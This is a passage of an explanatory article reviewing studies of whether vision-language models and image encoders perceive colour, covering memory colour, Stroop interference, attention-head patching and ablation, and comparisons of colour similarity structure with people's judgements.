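| Program that compares pixels | same | same | same | left |
| Recall that "the squares match" | same | same | same | same |
| Recall that "the left one looks lighter" | left | left | left | left |
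| Learned rule about backgrounds | left | right | same | left |

The separate question about pixels is needed because a model that answers "same" in the first column may have misunderstood "looks". If the model reports the pixels correctly and its answers about appearance change with the surroundings, neither poor measurement nor a memorised answer explains the results well.

In this design, a model could give the same answers as a person by applying a learned rule about backgrounds. Such a rule predicts the direction of an illusion but not its size. An experimenter could measure this size by asking people and models to choose, from a row of greys on a neutral background, the one that looks most like the target. A model that relied only on the rule would be unlikely to match the size of people's errors across many unfamiliar scenes, including the larger effect of dark backgrounds.

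Flachot and colleagues' network shows why even that would not establish that the model and people use the same process. The experimenter would also have to remove shadows, local contrast and other cues one at a time, and check whether the model's errors changed in the same way as people's.

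## The colour an object usually has and the colour in the picture

Surroundings can change how a colour looks, and knowledge of the object may too. People asked to adjust a picture of a banana until it looks grey tend to stop at a slightly bluish colour. The usual explanation is that a truly grey banana looks slightly yellow to them, and the added blue cancels the yellow. The effect also occurs with man-made things such as Smurfs and German letterboxes, and it is strongest for blue and yellow objects. Researchers disagree about whether knowledge changes how the colour looks or only how people judge it.

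Either way, the effect in people is small, and they don't mistake a grey banana for a yellow one. The object-colour guesser makes a much larger error because it outputs "yellow" for a banana of any colour.

### Answers without a picture

To test for guessing, researchers need objects whose usual colour people agree on. In *Transferring Knowledge from Vision to Language*, Norlund, Hagström and Johansson (2021) asked 11 people to choose a basic colour term for each of many familiar things. They kept the 109 things on which at least eight agreed, including tomatoes, elephants and grass.

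Norlund and colleagues then put the same questions to BERT, a language model that receives only text. It was right 25% of the time, barely better than a program that always gave the most common colour (23%). After further training on 4.7 million picture captions, without the pictures, it was right 72% of the time. When they removed every caption that contained both one of the objects and a colour word, about 6% of the total, before this training, its score rose only to 46%. Much of BERT's knowledge of usual colours therefore came directly from captions that stated them.

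A vision-language model could do equally well on ordinary photographs of these objects without using the photographs. In *Controlling for Stereotypes in Multimodal Language Model Evaluation*, Malik and Johansson (2023) checked for this in three early models that complete sentences such as "The color of this banana is ...". They tested the models on pictures of each of the 109 objects in its usual colour and in an unusual one, such as a green tomato, and on a completely black picture.

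| Model | Correct, usual colour shown | Correct, unusual colour shown | Gives the usual colour for a black picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualBERT | 23% | 8% | 28% |
| LXMERT | 72% | 11% | 69% |
| FLAVA | 74% | 69% | 8% |

LXMERT and FLAVA did equally well on ordinary pictures. But when the colour was unusual, LXMERT usually repeated its answer for the ordinary picture, while FLAVA mostly named the new colour. FLAVA also answered "black" for 92% of the black pictures.

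LXMERT came close to guessing colours from the object alone, but it did make some use of the picture. For things with no usual colour, such as cars and houses, it named the colour correctly 47% of the time. It seems to have relied on the picture more when the object had no usual colour.

A black picture is a weaker test than a picture of an object in the wrong colour. The sentence already mentions a banana, so the model doesn't need to recognise one, and "yellow" is arguably a sensible answer when no banana is visible. A model could answer from memory when the picture is black and still use every real photograph properly.

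### Recoloured photographs

The blue strawberry comes from Visual CounterFact, the set of recoloured photographs that Golovanevsky and colleagues created in 2025. They collected photographs of objects that have a well-known colour, each on a plain white background. For each object, they picked a new colour that looked clearly different from the usual one and to which the model LLaVA-NeXT assigned a low probability. Software then outlined the object and changed its hue but kept its texture and shading. This produced 575 pairs of original and recoloured pictures.

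Golovanevsky and colleagues asked three open models two questions about each picture: "What color is this strawberry?" and "What color are most strawberries?" The last two columns below show how ideal versions of two of the labelling programs would score if they ignored the question's wording.

| Question | Picture | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro | Name table | Object-colour guesser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
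| This strawberry | original | 82% | 85% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| This strawberry | recoloured | 82% | 84% | 83% | 100% | 0% |
| Most strawberries | original | 84% | 87% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Most strawberries | recoloured | 38% | 47% | 43% | 0% | 100% |

The second row shows that the models named the new colour almost as often as they had named the original one, so they were not just guessing each object's usual colour. Many of their mistakes were also close to the new colour, such as "gold" for orange.

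The fourth row shows the opposite problem. When asked about strawberries in general, the models often gave the colour of the one in the picture, as a name table would. A person looking at a blue strawberry would still say that most strawberries are red.

The models could have read the answers in the third row from the original pictures, so that row doesn't prove that they knew the usual colours. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Golovanevsky and colleagues changed the models' internal states. They recorded the states that the two questions produced for the same recoloured picture and averaged the difference over the whole set. They then added this average difference to a model's states while it answered. In one direction, this changed 90–94% of answers from the usual colour to the colour shown, and in the other direction it changed 46–57% back to the usual colour. The models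 had therefore stored many of the usual colours that they failed to report.

### Drawings with little or no colour

A fully recoloured photograph leaves little doubt about the colour shown. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) tested pictures with much less colour. They coloured between 0% and 100% of each object in black-and-white outline drawings, using small square patches. Some drawings had the object's usual colour and others had an unusual one. A third group showed plain shapes, such as pentagons, which have no usual colour.

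Five models and 173 people answered the question "What color is the [object] in the image?" The models, all of which now have successors, were GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-9B.

When an object had no colour, Claude Opus 4.6 and the people never named its usual colour, but every other model did in 15–25% of cases. None of the models named a colour for an uncoloured shape, so these answers must have come from knowledge of the objects.

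When 20% of the object had its usual colour, all five models named that colour for more than half of the objects, while about 70% of people's answers were "white". For plain shapes, the models' answers were close to people's. When more than 55% of the object was coloured, both models and people nearly always named the added colour, even if it was unusual for the object.

The people had an advantage at 0% because they chose from three buttons: white, the colour under test and a third colour that did not appear. The "white" button made it obvious that white was an acceptable answer, and the models had no such hint. An uncoloured apple in a colouring book isn't clearly a white apple, and some people might have said "red" or "it has no colour" if they had answered in their own words. This weakens the comparison with people, but Claude Opus 4.6 never gave the usual colour, even without the hint.

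Nemitz and colleagues also asked each model to state a rule for how much of an object must have a colour before the object counts as that colour. The models' answers often broke these rules. GPT-5-mini's did so in nearly 60% of cases when the added colour was the object's usual colour. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 was given a picture of an apple that was 10% red. It estimated the red area at 15–25%, set a threshold of 30%, described the apple as mostly white, and then answered "red".

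Poor measurement does not explain these contradictions. In a separate test, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6 estimated the coloured area fairly accurately.

People also broke their own rules. Those who stated a rule before seeing the drawings said on average that 60% of an object should be coloured, but they switched their answer at about 33%. Nemitz and colleagues attribute this to people's tendency to overestimate coloured areas, typically by 10–20%, which would explain much of the gap but probably not all of it. Unlike the models' answers, people's answers did not depend on whether the drawing showed a familiar object or a plain shape.

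The models' answers for unusual colours are harder to explain. They labelled a mostly white strawberry "blue" more readily than people did. Nemitz and colleagues think that recognising the object activates its usual colour, which then competes with the colour in the picture. But strawberries are usually red, so this doesn't explain why the models answered "blue".

The models may instead have treated the white areas as blank paper, because strawberries are rarely white, and named the only colour left. What they had learned about the object would then have led them to reject white, not to supply red. This would explain the results for partly coloured objects, in both usual and unusual colours, and why the results differed for plain shapes, which can easily be white. It can't explain why four models named a colour when the drawing had none, so those answers remain the clearest evidence of guessing.

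### Swapping parts of two answers

Test scores show which colour a model outputs but not what determines whether that is the colour in the picture or the usual colour learned in training. Lietzow and colleagues studied this in five small open models, with 3 to 10 billion parameters each. They used a 469-picture version of Visual CounterFact and dropped two pictures in which the usual and new colours overlapped.

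Five models were asked "What color is this strawberry here?" and "What color is a strawberry usually?" Each model answered the first question correctly for at least 86% of the recoloured pictures. On the second, scores ranged from 18% to 56%, and four of the five models were wrong more often than right. Most of the wrong answers named the colour in the picture.

The researchers then looked for the parts of each model that decide between the two answers. They concentrated on attention heads, small units that copy information from one position in the input to another, such as from part of the picture to the point where the answer begins. The five models have between 208 and 1,024 heads each. To find out which ones matter, Lietzow and colleagues used activation patching, which replaces part of one run of the model with the matching part of another:

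1. Show the model a blue strawberry and ask what colour it is here. The model answers "blue". Record the output of every head at the point where the answer begins.
2. Show the same picture and ask what colour strawberries usually are. The model answers "red". Record the outputs again.
3. Repeat the second question, but replace one head's output with the output recorded in step 1.
4. Measure how far this moves the answer from "red" towards "blue".
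5. Do the same in the other direction, then repeat the procedure for every head and every picture.

The measurement in step 4 uses the scores that a model gives to possible next words. Let Δ be the score for "red" minus the score for "blue". The effect of the swap, called the restoration score, is:

R = (Δ after the swap − Δ before the swap) / (Δ in the run that supplied the output − Δ before the swap)

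Suppose Δ is +4 when the question is about strawberries in general, so "red" is ahead, and −6 when it is about the strawberry in the picture. If swapping one head lowers Δ from +4 to +1, then R = (1 − 4) / (−6 − 4) = 0.3. Swapping that head alone moves Δ 30% of the way from its value in the first run to its value in the second.

Most heads had almost no effect. Between 2.5% and 4.8% of each model's heads stood out, including some that moved the answer in the wrong direction. The heads that moved it in the expected direction made up 1.6–3.8% of the total.

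### Removing the heads

Patching shows that a head can change an answer, but not that the answer depends on that head. Lietzow and colleagues tested this with ablation, which means disabling part of a model to see what goes wrong. They zeroed the output of every head that had moved the answer in the expected direction, then asked both questions again. The last two columns show how often the model switched to the other colour.

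| Model | Pictures used | Heads removed | "Usually" answers that switched | "Here" answers that switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | 73 | 9 of 576 | 84.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 212 | 21 of 784 | 68.4% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 80 | 24 of 1,024 | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 121 | 8 of 208 | 95.9% | 0.8% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 177 | 12 of 672 | 88.7% | 1.7% |

Without these few heads, the models mostly gave the colour in the picture instead of the object's usual colour. Their answers about the picture hardly changed, so removing the heads had not damaged the models in general. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that these models report the colour in the picture by default and need a small set of heads to override it with stored knowledge.

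The importance of individual heads varied between models. In PaliGemma 3B, removing a single head switched 59% of the "usually" answers. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing any one head switched no more than about 9%, so the effect depended on many heads.

The same heads matter for more than colour. Lietzow and colleagues repeated the experiment with odd scenes, such as a snowplough clearing sand, and found nearly all of the same heads. Removing the heads selected on these scenes switched 38–59% of answers about what is usual and 4–14% of answers about the picture, though each model had only 17 to 33 usable scenes. The heads therefore seem to help a model answer from general knowledge instead of from the picture, and are not a store of object colours.

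The main result covers only between 73 and 212 of the 467 pictures, because Lietzow and colleagues kept a picture only if the model had answered both questions about it correctly. This makes sense for studying how a model switches between two correct answers. But it also removed every case in which a model called a blue strawberry "red" when asked about the picture, so the experiment can't explain that error.

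The selection may also have made the difference between the two questions look larger. Most of the models usually failed the question about usual colours, so even when they got it right, "red" may have scored only slightly higher than "blue", and a small disturbance could reverse the order. The answers about the picture probably had a wider margin, so the same disturbance might not have changed them.

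How the researchers chose the heads also affected the results. In the main experiment, they kept the picture the same and changed the question, which favours heads that respond to the question. In a further check, they kept the question the same and swapped the original picture for the recoloured one. Removing the heads found this way changed 41% of Qwen-VL 3B's answers about the picture but only 1% of its answers about usual colours, the reverse of the main result. LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen-VL 7B showed the same reversal, but the two PaliGemma models did not.

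In at least some models, then, reporting the colour in the picture also depends on particular heads. Lietzow and colleagues reply that 41% is still well below the 68–96% in the main experiment, so answers about the picture are harder to disrupt. The evidence supports this weaker claim better than the claim that such answers need no special machinery.

Results also conflict on which colour comes first. Golovanevsky and colleagues read off the most likely answer after each layer of LLaVA-NeXT. When they asked what colour most strawberries are, the usual colour tended to gain strength first, and the colour in the picture overtook it in the last layers. The patching experiments suggest that the colour in the picture becomes available first.

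The choice of cases might partly explain this. In the 2025 study, LLaVA-NeXT usually ended with the colour in the picture, whereas the patching study kept only cases that ended with the usual colour. In both studies, the model usually ended with the colour that appeared later.

Unlike test scores, these experiments provide evidence that particular internal states help cause a colour answer. They do not show that any of those states represents the colour of a surface, because the lighting never changed. Researchers could test for that by swapping states between pictures of the same surface under two different lights.

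### Strong and weak evidence

Nemitz and colleagues found models that relied too much on an object's usual colour, while Lietzow and colleagues found models that relied on it too little. Model size does not explain this difference, because Qwen3.5-9B is about as large as the models in the patching study, yet it was one of the four that named colours for uncoloured drawings.

The difference between the pictures is a more likely explanation. A recoloured photograph shows one clear colour across the whole object, with natural shading. An outline drawing shows little or no colour, and viewers know that such drawings often leave colour out. The results for the drawings support this explanation, since the models nearly always named even an unusual colour once it covered more than 55% of the object.

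Both results could come from weighing the colour in the picture against the colour the object usually has. Suppose a model starts with odds of 50 to 1 that a strawberry is red rather than blue. A photograph of a solidly blue strawberry might be 10,000 times more likely if the fruit is blue than if it is red. The odds then become 10,000 / 50, or 200 to 1, in favour of blue. An uncoloured outline is about equally likely for a red or a blue strawberry, so the odds stay at about 50 to 1 in favour of red.

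This is a sensible way to guess the colour of the fruit in a drawing, but it gives the wrong answer when the question is about the drawing itself. The numbers are only an illustration, and neither study shows that models combine evidence like this. The rule also doesn't explain why models say that strawberries are usually blue, since one odd photograph should hardly affect that answer. The models therefore also have trouble working out whether a question is about the picture or about the object in general.

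Neither study tests whether models show the small effect that memory colour has on people. An experimenter could test this by showing a model pictures of bananas and plain discs in a range of tints, from slightly yellow to slightly blue, and asking which banana and which disc look most neutral.

| System | Most neutral disc | Most neutral banana |
|---|---|---|
| Name table with fine enough colour names | true grey | true grey |
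| Typical person | true grey | slightly blue |
| Object-colour guesser | no object to go on | none, because every banana is "yellow" |

If the model chose a slightly blue colour only for the banana, that would suggest that what it had learned about bananas had shifted its judgement without replacing the colour in the picture. As with illusions, the model's training data might also describe the effect, so the experimenter should include unfamiliar objects whose usual colours the model learns only during the experiment.

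### Colour words in the wrong ink

A written word can also interfere with naming a visible colour. In the Stroop task, which the American psychologist John Ridley Stroop published in 1935, people see colour words in coloured ink and have to name the ink's colour. If the word "red" appears in blue, the right answer is "blue". People take longer when the word doesn't match the ink, but they still answer accurately.

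This delay happens because reading is automatic for most adults, not because their colour vision is poor. A person who could not read would not have it. Likewise, a model that shows no interference may be bad at reading rather than good at seeing colours. A table that matches pixel values to colour names would get every answer right if it received only the ink's pixel values.

Training on pictures and captions can teach a model to use written words, because captions often repeat the words visible in a picture. In 2021, OpenAI's researchers stuck a paper label with the word "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. The experiment involved recognising objects, not ink colours, but *What Color Is the Text?* (2025) cites earlier evidence that vision-language models have a strong bias towards reading text over judging visual features.

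Stroop tests of these models are hard to interpret when the question is unclear. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) put the question "What color is the word in this image?" to six models that answer in text. The models often gave the colour the word named instead of its ink colour. About 19% of answers from GIT, one of the six, matched neither.

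The researchers deliberately chose a question that could refer to either the ink or the colour the word names. A model that answers "red" for the word "red" in blue ink may therefore still have detected the blue. Some replies mentioned both, such as "The word BLUE is written in red". These replies show that the model registered the ink and the word separately, although an examiner who accepted only one-word answers would have had trouble scoring them.

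*Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested 13 open models on pairs of colour words. The task was to ignore the words' meanings and give only the two ink colours, in order. The researchers measured the probability that each model assigned to the correct second colour. This can reveal interference from the words' meanings even when the answer is right, much as reaction times do in people.

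*What Color Is the Text?* made the task harder by printing the question inside the picture, next to the conflicting word, so that the vision encoder had to handle both together. The researchers conclude that current models have not truly overcome the Stroop effect, despite better scores on other colour tests. But a model could fail this test without having any difficulty with colour, because it could confuse the question with the word it is supposed to judge.

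### Long lists

The Stroop study that received the most press coverage in 2026 was mainly about attention. Patel, Wang and Fan presented an early version, *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention* (2025), at a conference, and PNAS Nexus later published the full study. They argue that language models lack the executive control that people use to suppress an automatic response. The models tested included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5, according to Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*.

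The models had to name the ink colours of lists of words. Their accuracy fell sharply as the lists grew longer, whereas people remained accurate. According to heise's *Stroop effect*, the models scored 0% on lists of 40 words in which some words matched their ink colour and others did not.

Patel and colleagues used a control to separate colour from attention. They replaced each colour word with a row of coloured Xs of the same length, and the models then named all the colours correctly, as heise reports. The models could identify the inks and give a long series of answers, so poor colour naming cannot explain why their performance collapsed on the colour test. The collapse happened only when they also had to ignore the meanings of the words.

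A single mismatched word, with clear instructions, is therefore a better test of whether a model can use the colour in the picture. If the model succeeds with one word and with a long row of coloured Xs but fails with a long list of words, its problem is keeping to the task. If it also fails with the Xs, the examiner should first ask it to name the same colours one at a time, to check whether it loses its place in the list.

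## Similarity between colours and what a matching structure proves

People with colour vision know how colours relate to each other as well as what they are called. Orange is closer to red than to blue, and turquoise lies between blue and green. The full pattern of these relations is a person's similarity structure. A model has one too if its answers or internal states differ more for some pairs of colours than for others. Researchers can then check how well the two structures match.

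### Tables of differences

An experimenter records a person's structure by showing two colours at a time and asking how different they look, for example from 0 (very similar) to 7 (very different). The experimenter puts the answers in a table with one entry per pair. For 93 colours there are 93 × 92 / 2 = 4,278 pairs, so researchers usually average the ratings of many people.

A vision-language model can rate pairs of colours in the same way. An encoder can't answer questions, so researchers give it one colour at a time and compare the embeddings. The usual measure of difference is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. The cosine formula is the one used earlier to score estimates of the light, but each embedding has hundreds of numbers instead of three.

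Here are invented tables for a person and a model, with only four colours.

| Pair | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 2 | 2 |
| Green and blue | 3 | 3 |
| Orange and green | 4 | 5 |
| Red and blue | 5 | 4 |
| Red and green | 6 | 7 |
| Orange and blue | 7 | 6 |

The simplest way to compare the tables is to check whether the pairs come in the same order. Spearman's rank correlation measures this:

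ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's positions in the two orders. Two of the six pairs have the same position in both tables and four are one place apart, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/210 = 0.89. ρ would be 1 if the orders were identical and about 0 if they were unrelated.

### Matching colours without their names

A correlation of 0.89 is high, but calculating it requires assuming that the model's red corresponds to the person's red. Gromov–Wasserstein alignment doesn't need this assumption. It uses no colour names, and finds the matching between the two sets of colours that makes the differences between colours in one set agree best with those in the other.

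There are 24 ways to match four colours with four others. Matching each colour with itself leaves four pairs off by 1, so the squared errors add up to 4. Swapping red with orange and green with blue reduces the error to zero, because the person's difference of 6 between red and green equals the model's difference of 6 between orange and blue, and the other five pairs also agree. The program therefore returns the swap, which matches all four colours wrongly.

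It still matches warm colours with warm ones and cool colours with cool ones. The model shares the person's coarse division of the colours but not the finer relations, and the correlation did not show this difference.

For larger tables, the program minimises this sum:

GWD = min Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl

D_ij is the difference between colours i and j in one table, D′_kl is the difference between colours k and l in the other, and Γ_ik is the share of colour i that the program assigns to colour k. Researchers then restore the names and count how many colours the program matched with themselves. With 93 colours, random matching would get about 1.1% right.

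The method can reveal large differences between networks. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) applied it to pictures of 1,854 objects. CLIP models matched up to about 20% of the objects correctly. Networks trained on pictures without labels or captions matched individual objects no better than chance, but matched objects to the right category, such as animals or vehicles, more often than chance.

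The matching rate can also be too harsh. A model that confused every shade with its closest neighbour would score zero, the same as one that matched red with green.

### Which encoders come closest to people

In an early comparison, neural networks matched perceived colour differences less closely than wavelets, a fixed set of mathematical filters. Nadler, Darragh-Ford and colleagues (2023), in *Divergences in Color Perception between Deep Neural Networks and Humans*, gave three networks plain coloured squares. They compared distances between the embeddings with distances in a colour space that, like CIELAB, is meant to match perceived differences. The correlation was 0.95 for the wavelets, 0.75 for a network trained to copy artistic styles, and only 0.50 and 0.42 for two networks trained to classify objects.

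Nadler and colleagues then asked 100 people which of two pairs of colours was more alike. The filters matched the majority's choice 71% of the time, the style network 66%, and the two classifiers 57% and 47%. Guessing would give 50%.

The way they chose the colour pairs exaggerated the gap. They picked 140 of the 200 pairs because the filters and one of the classifiers, a ResNet, strongly disagreed on them. When both pairs in a question came from this group, the filters beat the ResNet by 67% to 41%. When at least one pair came from the other 60, the filters led by only 77% to 71%.

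Plain distance in the colour space did best, at 73%. The distance formula contains no information about surfaces or lamps, and is much like a name table that outputs distances instead of words. A system can therefore agree closely with people about plain squares without representing surfaces.

Later studies differ on which networks are most human-like. In 2025, Wickramanayaka and Oizumi compared 16 networks with people's similarity judgements of 93 colours. According to Ehab and colleagues, only the CLIP models in that study matched the fine structure of those judgements.

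*Beyond Color Geometry* (Igali and Shamoi, 2026) reached a different ranking with 11 encoders. Its human reference was COLIBRI, a model of colour naming based on a survey of 2,496 people. COLIBRI gives each colour a degree of membership in each of 86 overlapping categories, so a very dark red can be partly "dark red" and partly "black". Two colours count as similar if they belong to the same categories to similar degrees.

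Igali and Shamoi gave the encoders images of the 330 Munsell chips as shaded spheres. Masked autoencoders scored highest. These networks are trained to fill in the missing pixels in pictures with large parts hidden.

| Encoder | What it learned to do | Correlation with COLIBRI | After removing plain colour distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder, large | fill in hidden parts of pictures | 0.67 | 0.47 |
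| DINOv2, base | match altered versions of a picture | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| CLIP, base | match pictures with captions | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| ViT, base | recognise objects | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| OpenCLIP, large | match pictures with captions | 0.44 | −0.03 |

The last column is a partial correlation. Colours in the same category also tend to be close in CIELAB, so an encoder could agree with COLIBRI just by following colour distance. The partial correlation estimates how much agreement is left once that is taken into account:

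p = (ρ_mc − ρ_md ρ_cd) / √((1 − ρ_md²)(1 − ρ_cd²))

Here m is the model, c is COLIBRI and d is colour distance by CIEDE2000. If an encoder correlates at 0.6 with both COLIBRI and colour distance, and those two correlate at 0.7 with each other, then p = (0.6 − 0.42) / √(0.64 × 0.51) = 0.32. If another encoder also correlates at 0.6 with COLIBRI but only at 0.3 with colour distance, then p = (0.6 − 0.21) / √(0.91 × 0.51) = 0.57.

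The other encoder agrees with COLIBRI no better, but its partial correlation is much higher because it follows colour distance less closely. A high partial correlation therefore does not by itself show that an encoder is more human-like, although the masked autoencoders also scored highest before the adjustment.

Their lead may also have a simpler explanation. COLIBRI calculates its categories from hue, saturation and intensity, which it derives directly from RGB values, and masked autoencoders learn to reproduce RGB values. COLIBRI and the autoencoders could agree partly because both reflect the geometry of RGB, and adjusting for CIELAB distance would not fully remove this effect. Igali and Shamoi could test this by adjusting for RGB distance too.

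### Why CLIP's rank changes

Wickramanayaka and Oizumi used people's direct similarity judgements, whereas COLIBRI is based on how people name colours. Two greens can look clearly different and still share most of their category membership. An encoder could therefore match one of these references well and the other poorly.

The measures also test different things. Gromov–Wasserstein alignment depends on the exact spacing between colours, whereas Igali and Shamoi's rank correlation uses only order. A CLIP model had the highest score on their measure of how tightly an encoder groups colours of one category, although the differences were within the margin of error. CLIP also did better in Akbarinia's odd-one-out test, which used eight basic categories.

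CLIP's correlation with COLIBRI also depended on the type of picture, rising from 0.40 for flat squares to 0.56 for shaded spheres, while the masked autoencoders' scores barely changed. CLIP may perform worst on flat squares because they are unlike most captioned photographs.

Colour can also have little effect on the distances between an encoder's embeddings when pictures differ in other ways. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* tested CLIP on 90 pictures of colour words, each written in ink of a different colour from the one it named. For 87 of them, the picture's embedding was closer to the embedding of the written word than to that of the ink colour.

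In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) compared 360 pictures of rocks, which vary in lightness, grain, shine and hue. The distances from a CLIP-type encoder barely reflected how red or green the rocks were, correlating at 0.09 with human ratings. The similarity ratings of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a vision-language model, correlated at 0.75.

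GPT-4o scored only 0.32 when the researchers reduced its ratings to a map with eight dimensions, but 0.80 with ten. The smaller map left out much of the hue information in the ratings, so a poor match can come from the analysis as well as the model.

### The colour of an object and the colour behind it

A photograph usually contains many colours, and a useful representation has to record which colour belongs to what. Igali and Shamoi tested this with nearly 8,000 small photographs in which people had named the colours of the main object and the background. They trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict each colour name from an encoder's embedding, leaving the encoder unchanged. If a probe succeeds, the embedding contains information about the colour in an easily readable form.

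Encoders trained with captions were the most accurate on the object's colour, and masked autoencoders were the most accurate on the background's. Caption-trained encoders were 12 to 14 percentage points more accurate on the object than on the background. The gap was 7 to 11 points for encoders trained on object categories or altered pictures, and at most 2 points for masked autoencoders. Igali and Shamoi conclude that captions tie colour to the main object, which makes sense because captions usually describe that object.

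But CLIP's embeddings also carry a lot of information about objects, so the probe could have partly inferred colour from the object, as the object-colour guesser does. The photographs were balanced so that all eleven colour names were equally common, but particular objects could still tend to have particular colours. Repeating the test on recoloured photographs would show how much of the advantage came from guessing based on the object.

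### From a matching structure to perception

If an encoder matched people's similarity judgements for all 93 colours almost perfectly, the match would be hard to dismiss as luck, and it would go beyond naming the colours correctly. One could argue that a state represents orange partly because it lies between the states for red and yellow. On this view, a system whose states all had the right neighbours at the right distances would represent colours much as people do.

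An encoder whose states differ for different colours has at least colour response, the weakest sense of perceiving colour. But a match with human similarity structure would not establish surface representation, because these studies do not vary the colour of the light. Flachot and colleagues' networks suggest that the two need not occur together, since the networks that were most accurate under new lights had less human-like similarity structures than DeepCC.

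Researchers could adapt the method by including the same surfaces under several lights. An encoder that represented surface colour would treat grey paper under a warm lamp as more similar to grey paper under white light than to brown paper. Since a scene's embedding also reflects the tint of the lamp, researchers would first have to isolate the part that represents the paper's colour.

### A match from colour codes

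A more basic problem is that a system can have a human-like similarity structure without receiving any pictures. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2023) compares colour-difference ratings from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with those of 426 people with typical colour vision. The models rated the difference between colours from 0 to 7. They received each colour as a hex code, a short string such as #FF0000 that gives the red, green and blue values.

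| Compared with people with typical colour vision | Correlation | Colours matched |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, from hex codes | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| CIELAB, using CIEDE2000 | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5, from hex codes | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB distance | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

GPT-4 matched 85 of the 93 colours, although it had received only text. A version of GPT-4 that saw coloured patches did slightly worse. The 257 people with red-green colour blindness matched those with typical vision on only 7, although they do see colours. How closely a system matches people with typical vision is therefore not good evidence of whether it sees colours.

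The low score for CIELAB should be interpreted cautiously. GPT-4 answered on the same 0-to-7 scale as the people, while CIEDE2000 was designed to measure small differences between similar colours. It may put very different colours in roughly the right order but space them differently from people's ratings, which would lower its alignment score much more than its correlation.

GPT-4 is also an imperfect example of learning from text alone because, as Kawakita and colleagues note, its training may have included images. GPT-3.5 is a better example, but its match was much coarser. It often paired a colour with a similar one instead of the same one.

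A defender of the structural argument could point out that a hex code gives GPT-4 the same numbers that an encoder gets from a plain square. This weakens the evidence from encoders more than it strengthens the case for GPT-4. If a plain square contains no more information than a hex code, a match on plain squares can show only that the system has learned how colour values relate to people's judgements.

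Colour descriptions in ordinary words produce a much weaker match. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* gave language models descriptions such as "dark green" and compared the models' internal states with CIELAB. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match, the scores were mostly between 0 and 0.2. They tended to peak in the early to middle layers and, for the two large sets of descriptions, had fallen by about 80% at the last layer. The researchers conclude that the models have learned how languages describe colours but not much of the structure of colour perception.

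Even the peak may partly reflect shared words. "Dark green" and "light green" describe similar colours and share the word "green", so a program that counted shared words would show some agreement with CIELAB. Two results fit this explanation. Descriptions with a basic colour term scored three to four times higher at their peak than those without one. In three of the five text-only models, a check using smaller samples put the peak at the very start, before the model had combined information from different words.

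A classifier using one model's internal states could tell warm colours from cool ones with up to 96.7% accuracy. Looking up each colour's name in a list of warm colour words would probably work well too.

### What people blind from birth know

People who have never seen colours can also learn a great deal about them from language. Neuroscience News' *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* describes an experiment in which blind and sighted adults named the usual colours of objects, explained why the objects had those colours, and judged how likely two objects of the same kind were to share a colour. The blind participants did not always agree with sighted people that bananas are yellow, but they had much the same understanding of why objects have colours and when those colours are likely to vary.

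The object-colour guesser has the opposite strengths. It can correctly guess that bananas are yellow, but it cannot explain why two pens are more likely to differ in colour than two bananas.

Adults blind from birth also know something about which colours are similar. When judging phrases such as "redder than", they found it more natural to compare a red mug with a purple one than with a blue one. Sighted people's judgements depended more on how similar the colours were. Language seems to convey some of the structure of colour similarity, but perhaps not all of its detail.

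Evidence from materials supports the same conclusion. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* compared the structure of people's visual judgements of materials with that of their verbal descriptions. The two matched for broad categories but not for individual pictures.

### The inverted spectrum

A thought experiment, a version of which goes back to John Locke in the seventeenth century, challenges the idea that we can infer experience from structure.

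1. Suppose tomatoes look to Ann the way grass looks to Ben, and grass looks to Ann the way tomatoes look to Ben, with every other hue changed to match.
2. Ann and Ben learned colour words from the same objects, so both call tomatoes "red".
3. If the swap preserves all the differences between colours, they also give every pair of colours the same rating.
4. Their tables are then identical although their experiences differ, so a table cannot settle what a person's experience is like.

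The usual reply is that no such swap exists, because human colour space is asymmetrical. The strongest yellow on a screen is very light, with an L* of about 97, while the strongest blue is dark, at about 32. If someone's experiences of yellow and blue were swapped but lightness stayed the same, the strongest blue would look to them like a dark yellow, closer to brown or olive. Their ratings would change, and an experimenter could notice.

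In the four-colour tables, for example, the model's ratings are exactly what the person would give if their experiences of red and orange were swapped, and those of green and blue were too. Gromov–Wasserstein alignment detected the swap because the person gave every pair a different rating. If several pairs had had the same rating, some swaps would have left the ratings unchanged and gone undetected.

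Real data support the reply to some extent. In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) found that the similarity structures of people with typical colour vision could be matched without labels. If colour space had an exact symmetry, the right matching and the swapped one would have fit equally well. The result makes a hidden swap among ordinary human colours less plausible, though group averages can conceal unusual individuals.

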